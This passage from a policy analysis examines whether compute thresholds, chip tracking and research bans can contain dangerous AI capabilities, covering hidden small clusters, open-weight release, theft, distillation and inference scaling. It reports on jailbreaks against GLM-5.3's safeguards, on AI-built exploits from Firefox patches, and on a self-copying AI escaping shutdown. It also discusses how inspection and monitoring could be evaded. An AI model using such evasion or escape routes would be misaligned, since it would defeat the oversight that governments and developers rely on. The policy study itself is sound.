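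Aguirre describes the limit of 10²⁷ as "adjustable as appropriate" and doesn't tie it to a schedule. He accepts that the system would catch ever smaller clusters as chips improved, perhaps even individual GPUs, and that better algorithms might require a lower limit. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the compute needed for the most capable AI systems fell that fast, he writes, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long. Most estimates for language models are faster than that. Aguirre allows that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

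*A Narrow Path* aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years. A fixed limit of 10²⁷ operations could not last that long unless efficiency nearly stopped improving. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ after 20 years, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in about five minutes. The trend is unlikely to continue for 20 years, but the limit would fail long before then. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan also requires a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little compute they take. This rule would stay effective longer because it has no compute threshold to revise, but regulators would have to find out about the modifications.

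### How quickly the necessary facility shrinks

The size of the facility needed for a training run follows from the number of operations. Suppose that a cluster has N chips, that each can perform s operations per second, and that the run uses a fraction u of this speed for T seconds. The total number of operations, C, is:

C = N × s × u × T

If the type of chip, the fraction u and the length of the run stay the same, the number of chips needed is proportional to the number of operations. When algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the operations needed for a fixed capability fall by the same factor. A capability that needs a facility of F₀ H100-equivalents today will therefore need, after t years:

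F(t) = F₀ / aᵗ

The time until the facility shrinks to a given size F is ln(F₀/F) / ln(a). The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today. It's an illustration, since nobody knows what size of facility a particular dangerous capability would need, or whether the rate of progress will stay constant for so long.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough | Years until 100 are enough | Years until 1 is enough |
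|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility. They calculate that this threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year if efficiency kept improving at the historical rate. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. In the illustration, 16 H100-equivalents are enough after about eight years at the threefold rate and less than four at the tenfold rate.

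The 16-chip figure was a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a hobbyist wouldn't exceed the limit by accident. Those 16 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run impractical and say the limit might later have to drop to eight chips. However, MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 even now.

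The formula assumes that every training run takes the same time, but someone willing to train for six times as long needs only a sixth of the chips. While methods are improving tenfold a year, such long runs make little sense, because waiting a year for better methods and then training for a year gets more out of the same chips than training for both years. If an agreement froze the methods, very long runs would become more attractive, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters than the table suggests.

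A limit on cluster size also works only if the chips used for training have to be in one place. They normally do, because training needs very fast connections between them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which models trained across separate sites got comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual communication bandwidth. If such methods keep improving, developers might use several permitted clusters to train a model that would otherwise need a forbidden one. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to allow for this by counting chips at different sites as one cluster if they have a fast enough connection or work on the same task. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, a measure Barnett suggests as a possible response to distributed training.

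Finally, an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed, so as chips improve, the same number of H100-equivalents takes fewer chips and a smaller building. Aguirre estimates that running AI models at 10¹⁸ operations per second takes about 1,000 H100s, but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The facility that inspectors have to find could therefore shrink faster than the table shows.

### Controlling the chips that inspectors know about

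Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They examine how well each would work as the threshold falls.

To keep monitored chips compliant, Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the approach of Scher and colleagues, in which inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips. Cameras and instruments record what happens in the building, including its power use and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check it. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would keep working well as the threshold falls. The inspectors already monitor every chip in the building, so the monitoring doesn't fail just because a forbidden run needs fewer chips. It would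 cost more, because more facilities would be capable of a violation.

Switching off the chips is a dependable last resort, but it also stops all their permitted work. To avoid that, inspectors need tools to tell permitted work from forbidden training, and many of these tools don't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying a treaty were the least mature. For example, leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter inside each chip, and the counters would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

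Existing tools work better when owners cooperate. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network use, but nobody has systematically tested how well it works when the owner tries to mislead it. Aguirre is more optimistic and says that current AI chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version of the controls. Ansari agrees that regulators could adapt counters in the H100, but considers these counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging, the weakest option against an adversary. Aguirre's first version might therefore be good enough to regulate domestic companies, but probably not to enforce a treaty between rivals.

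A lower threshold also leaves inspectors less time. Under the assumptions of the 16-chip calculation, a data center with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations but less than three hours to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could notice a violation weeks after it began and still stop it. They would have to know what the chips were doing hour by hour to enforce the lower limit there. Monitoring each chip makes that possible in principle, but it requires the tools that Ansari considers immature.

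### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. In the worst case, they could stop all AI chip production. The number of factories to watch stays the same whether a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips or 100.

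The records would have to become more accurate, though. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 of them, a registry would have to lose track of about 0.5 percent of the world's chips before enough were missing for one run. If it takes 100, losing one chip in 202,000 would be enough. (These figures treat each chip as one H100.) Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that diverting enough chips becomes easier as the threshold falls, but they don't identify a cluster size at which tracking stops working.

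Control over the factories could eventually weaken. Nobody can secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If developers could train a dangerous model on simpler chips, a smaller plant would be enough. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to be larger and easier to find than the small data center it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find the data center first. Barnett also thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

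Good records of new chips can't make up for missing records of old ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world's supply. If 10,000 hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous model, they will still be enough even when inspectors are monitoring millions of newer, faster ones.

### Finding hidden facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include none of the listed measures for finding hidden capacity. Aguirre argues that verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. That is plausible for new chips, which those companies make, but less convincing for the millions of chips they have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding undeclared chips the task most likely to fail first.

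The detection floor is the smallest facility that inspectors or intelligence services can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, for facilities that aren't deliberately hidden. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

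Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters but gives off as much heat as a far larger building, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Cooling towers stand out beside a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

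At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center usually has the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits into a 12-meter container, with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect this to help much when there is nothing unusual to see.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns of use, but investigators could plausibly check a list of that length. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, about the power that 100 H100-equivalents draw. Many ordinary businesses also use that much power around the clock, so a data center of that size would not stand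 out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

With so many candidates, even an accurate screening method would send inspectors to many innocent sites. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million businesses, they would have 10,000 to check, which would raise the privacy problems discussed in a later section. The real error rate could be higher or lower, and Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other activities as AI training.

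Investigators can also start with the chips and trace their owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

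The bound isn't very reassuring, because a million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 or ten thousand clusters of 100. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that have never had a reason to report them, and there is no evidence that anyone has gathered them in one place. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog accounts for only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, but it covers only large data centers, and a government with legal powers could find many more chips.

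Scher and colleagues rely heavily on a government's powers within its own territory. It can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers and send the police to investigate. This may uncover a private company's cluster of a few hundred chips that no satellite would notice. A rival government would be much less reassured, because it can't be sure that the search was honest. A state can therefore probably detect smaller clusters on its own territory than another state can when checking the result. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

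In principle, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once if the threshold never changed and every new chip went to a monitored facility, because nobody could add to the hidden supply after the agreement began. Each time the threshold fell, inspectors would have to search again for smaller clusters. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, owners could legally keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored facilities. If the limit later fell to eight, inspectors would have to look for clusters of nine to 16 that nobody had been obliged to declare.

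### How firm the detection floor is

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from Clymer's study, which sampled only four data centers below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say this is enough to show that detection is possible at the larger size, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than published ones, and combining several sources of information should work better than satellite images alone. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view of the larger sizes, and think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably relatively easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

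Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Their estimates leave out consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, so they wouldn't apply if people could train dangerous models on those. The estimates also cover only what is technically possible. Laws, commercial secrecy or a government's refusal to admit inspectors could prevent enforcement even against facilities large enough to detect.

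The detection floor may also rise when measured in computing power, because satellites detect a facility's heat and size, not the number of operations it performs. If a new generation of chips did twice as much work for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt facility would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Good tracking of new chips would limit this effect, since hidden facilities would then contain mostly older ones.

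If the detection floor is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power needed for the capability in the illustration would drop below it after 2.1 years at the threefold rate, one year at the tenfold rate and about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Better detection would not postpone this by much. It would be a major technical achievement for intelligence agencies to find facilities a tenth of the size, with 1,000 H100-equivalents, but this would only add the same amount of time again at each rate.

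## Why controls on training do not contain copied models

The limits in the previous section apply to training, but someone who gets hold of a finished model only has to run it, which takes a few GPUs instead of Barnett's 10,000 to 100,000. Once copies are circulating, governments have to control the hardware that could run them, and most of it is far below the detection floor.

### Why running a model takes so little

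A common approximation puts the operations needed for training at 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so an answer of T tokens takes 2NT. The ratio between them is:

6ND / 2NT = 3D / T

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and a user asks for an answer of 10,000 tokens, training takes 4.5 billion times as many operations as the answer, whatever the model's size. An attacker serving only one user therefore needs far less computing power than an AI company's data centers provide.

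In practice, memory limits the attacker more than processing speed does, because the chips have to hold the model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the roughly one terabyte of weights in a top open-weight model. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, although their draft also limits the memory of such clusters.

Thirteen H100s cost about $520,000 to buy, but an attacker can rent them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model used these fixes to find ways to attack six recent releases, with about $1,000 of compute per release.

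Barnett sees two ways to police the use of a model dangerous enough to need containing. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Both would require governments to move even small clusters into monitored sites. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the model would cost far less.

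In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found that large providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings also assume that people use models through a commercial provider, so they don't apply to someone running a downloaded copy on a private machine.

### Open release

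The easiest way to get a copy of a model is to download its published weights. A government can forbid a developer to publish weights, and a developer can decide not to publish them, but neither can control the copies once thousands of people have them.

A single developer can release a capability that all the others are withholding. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests and never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic,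 which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiments support their assessment of GLM-5.3's abilities.

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A ban on releasing dangerous weights would therefore need the Chinese government's support. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't decided whether to crack down on open-weight models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable.

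A government that waited for a developer's announcement would have little time to test the model for dangerous abilities and reach a decision. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16 and released the weights eleven days later, on July 27. A ban would therefore probably have to require approval before any release.

### Theft

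Preventing theft depends on information security, which fails as soon as one copy leaves the developer's systems. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. Developers also have many copies to guard. Barnett notes that during training they normally run numerous instances of a model on different chips and save checkpoints.

Theft does less damage than open release if the thieves keep the model to themselves. Authorities who discovered the theft might stop the model from spreading further, although they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. If good security prevents the theft but an open-weight model with the same ability comes out four months later, the security has delayed the spread of that ability by four months.

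### Distillation

Distillation requires a stronger model's outputs but not its weights, so the law and policy site Just Security treats controls on weights and controls on outputs as separate problems.

A company can control its model's outputs by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can ask, watching for bulk collection of answers, or withholding the model altogether. These measures lose most of their value once others can train on the outputs of a comparable open-weight model instead.

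In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, distilled its large R1 model into a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the resulting model scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 model of that size had scored 47 percent four months earlier.

Limits on training compute apply to distillation, since the student model needs some training, but it needs much less if the developer starts from a model someone else has trained. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on related ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging an existing model. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. Inspectors enforcing it would have to find runs a tenth the size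 of those covered by the main ban.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly a capability spreads beyond its first developer's control. Epoch AI measures this lag for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, measures it for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives a more recent estimate using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

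| Comparison with the best closed models | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, general ability | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
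| Best model that runs on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

To calculate the four-month figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better, then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher outright. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

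Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached its current score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a figure from a release date looks shorter than an average over time.

Both methods probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, which neither index includes. Long-term trends are even harder to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different years, because every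 benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

The consumer figure is older, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, contained nothing newer in late November 2026. The figure refers to a card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500. In July 2025, for example, South Korea's LG released a 32-billion-weight model that scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, one point below OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

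In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was less capable than the best closed models when it was released, so the forecast implies that models running on one RTX 5090 lag the best closed models by well over a year.

All these lags are much shorter than the time it takes for training to become cheap. In the earlier illustration, the cost of a $100 million training run took three and a half years to fall to $10,000 if methods improved tenfold a year. An open-weight release can give anyone a similar capability in four to seven months, because a developer with a large budget does the training and gives away the model.

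Chip controls could lengthen the lag by slowing those developers, but the leading ones don't need the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took perhaps 86 times as many operations (5 × 10²⁶). The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but a ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would have stopped Grok 4 and allowed Kimi K2.5.

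### More ability without more training

A user can also make a model more capable by spending more compute on running it. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. In hacking this is often easy, because a program can check whether the attack succeeded. A novice following instructions to make a pathogen would have to test each attempt in a laboratory, which is much harder.

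This weakens any rule that counts only training operations. Ansari gives a hypothetical capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it compensates with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. That hundredfold saving equals two years of progress at the tenfold rate. Regulators could allow for it by setting the threshold a hundred times lower, but users may find better ways to run a model after its developer has finished training it. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice all attach their thresholds to training and do not mention inference.

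Aguirre's limit in *Keep the Future Human* does count the operations used to run a model, but regulators could apply it to a downloaded model only if they knew about every machine running a copy.

Users must pay for extra inference on every task. Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, it may be dangerous only on clusters that inspectors already monitor. This protection would also weaken as inference got cheaper. Roodman and Bye found that the price of inference for a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. If that continued, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

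### Why nobody can verify deletion

If a developer trained a dangerous model and then agreed to destroy it, other governments could not confirm that it had done so. Inspectors can watch a company erase a file, but they can't show that no other copy exists. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Ordinary training spreads copies and checkpoints across many chips. Tamper-proof logs of what happened to each copy would help, but someone might still reconstruct the weights from physical signals from the hardware, such as changes in its power use. The developer is the hardest adversary to rule out, because it controls the building and could extract a copy before inspectors arrive.

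Barnett concludes that once anyone trains a dangerous model, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for attempts to move the weights. Even that monitoring could begin too late to prevent copying, so a rival state would have to assume that a copy survived and might keep its own dangerous models.

A compute threshold set too high is therefore much harder to correct than one set too low. Officials can raise a low threshold later, but lowering a high one does nothing about models that already exist. The problem would be worse with a model that could copy itself to new servers and run without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered stopping such a system by shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, though either measure might fail.

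### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed an export control on two closed models, requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

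According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model anyone could download and run across borders. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. The reversal is weaker evidence about Khawam's argument, because Anthropic had never published the weights of either model and could switch them off.

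The obvious time to control an open-weight model is before its developer releases it. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports covered only the weights of closed models, and Just Security published an argument that extending such controls to open models would be porous and ineffective. The US government could still require American companies to get a license before publishing weights. But on Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a rule that covered only American companies would leave the most capable open-weight model available to download.

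Cloud companies are another possible chokepoint, since many people who download a model rent the chips to run it. Ansari discusses proposals to make these companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. Such checks are simpler for training, where a few large customers book chips for weeks, than for inference, where software sends enormous numbers of small requests. In both cases, the checks would miss anyone who uses their own chips.

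Controls on chips are still useful against harms that need a lot of computing power. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that smaller labs couldn't use today's open-weight models to start a cycle of self-improving AI, because the research and training would take far too much computing power. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but the point about computing power is sound. Chip controls can also limit how many copies of a model an attacker runs at once.

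Khawam's claim is therefore convincing for unpublished models and for uses that need many chips, but it doesn't hold for an attacker who needs only one copy of a public model. If that model fits on a gaming card, the only hardware left to control is the gaming cards in people's homes.

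## What could stop the threshold from falling

The compute needed for a fixed capability falls because researchers keep finding better ways to train models. To make its threshold last longer, a government could ban that research or deny researchers the compute they need for experiments. The decline might also end on its own if the capability requires some minimum amount of compute, whatever the training method. Any of these would affect how soon someone outside the regime could train a model more dangerous than those whose weights are already public, but the public models would remain available.

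### What a ban on research would cover

Scher and colleagues have the most detailed plan for restricting research. They don't think limits on training are enough by themselves, because better algorithms would produce more capable models within the same limits. Besides limiting training runs and unmonitored clusters, their draft agreement would restrict four kinds of research in its Article VIII:

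- Training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or get around the compute thresholds.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The ban would cover chip design because a data center with more efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Governments would still encourage work on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. An office of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could carry out, fund, publish or teach.

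Officials would find it hard to draw these lines. The draft lists selecting and generating data, along with designing models, among the methods for creating advanced models. Covering data is probably necessary, since better data seems to explain a large part of recent progress. But people filter and clean text for many ordinary reasons, so forbidden research on data would be harder to recognize than a new kind of model.

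Training runs between 10²² operations and the ban at 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval, so inspectors would see these runs most clearly. A developer would have to submit the training code and data beforehand, and the technical body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model. Any technique in the code that wasn't on the approved list would be evidence of forbidden research.

Runs below 10²² operations would need no report, and anyone could do them on an unmonitored cluster of up to 16 H100s. How far such a cluster could go follows from the earlier formula for the number of operations in a training run, rearranged to give the time:

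T = C / (N × s × u)

An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent of that speed perform 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵, operations per second. They would need 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days, to reach 10²² operations, and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume 50 percent use and an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's speed. The agreement would count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so an owner using the faster format would reach the limit sooner. On either calculation, the owner could easily do many small experiments but would struggle to complete a banned run.

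Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register their chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

### How governments would track researchers

Each government would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers whose work is close to restricted topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and could track where they now worked. They could also place auditors in former AI labs and in organizations where forbidden research would be hard to tell from permitted research.

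Whether this is feasible depends on how many people matter. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed on recent papers about leading models and estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Probably only hundreds of them are critical to building the most advanced models. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget for such a model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

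Top researchers are so few that a government would struggle to recruit them for a large secret project without anybody noticing, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*. Their scarcity is less reassuring about efficiency research, which a small group can do and which may not need any of Luan's 150 people. Scher and colleagues concede that an attempt to develop an entirely different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

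The agreement would rely heavily on whistleblowers to uncover violations. Governments would have to offer them asylum and protect them and their families from retaliation, and confidentiality contracts could not bind them. Governments could also request up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspicious sites in any one country, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to depend on its own intelligence services.

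Barnett expects that governments unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centers would also keep them out of classified research programs. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government can correct many enforcement failures later, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Once a more efficient method is widely known, the threshold has to come down permanently.

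Scher and colleagues want to stop algorithmic progress completely, but a partial slowdown is more realistic. After corresponding with them, their MIRI colleague Rahman (2026) assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that algorithmic efficiency would still grow by a factor of 1.5 each year under the agreement, compared with a factor of 3 today. In the earlier illustration, a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would then need fewer than 10,000 after 5.7 years instead of 2.1, and fewer than 100 after 17 years instead of 6.3.

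That would be a valuable delay, but nobody has tested whether a research ban could achieve it. The 50 percent figure is a modeling assumption. One large discovery could also eliminate several years of the delay. An advance as big as the transformer, which cut the compute needed for language models about sevenfold, would equal almost five years of progress at the slower rate.

### The request to pause cryptography research

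In late 2026, the US government reportedly tried to restrain a much narrower field of AI research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times story of December 3. According to the story, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further research was to be done by a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

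*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the labs to pause, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

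In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) say that while testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they promptly told the government. They have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but the statement doesn't mention a pause.

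The statement argues against slowing legitimate research, on the grounds that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. In support, it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger. The companies have an interest in continuing their research, but both found weaknesses, which supports the argument. If only one had paused, the other could still have made its discovery.

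This was an easy case in several ways. The government had to deal with only two or three companies, all in its own country and already cooperating. The weak cryptography can also be replaced with newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, that don't share its weaknesses, so even a short delay is useful because it gives people time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

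Restrictions on AI efficiency research would have to cover far more people, in many countries, and for some dangerous capabilities there may be no safer standard to switch to. Compliance would also be much harder to verify. Even in this case, outsiders can't tell from the public record whether any research stopped or whether the government asked for it to stop. A rival government would want much better evidence before restraining its own researchers.

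### Whether scarce compute would slow discovery

If governments could deny researchers the compute to test new ideas, they might not have to police the ideas themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this possibility using 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open-weight models. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

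Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under different limits on computing power. About half would have been possible if each project could use no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half if each could use no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

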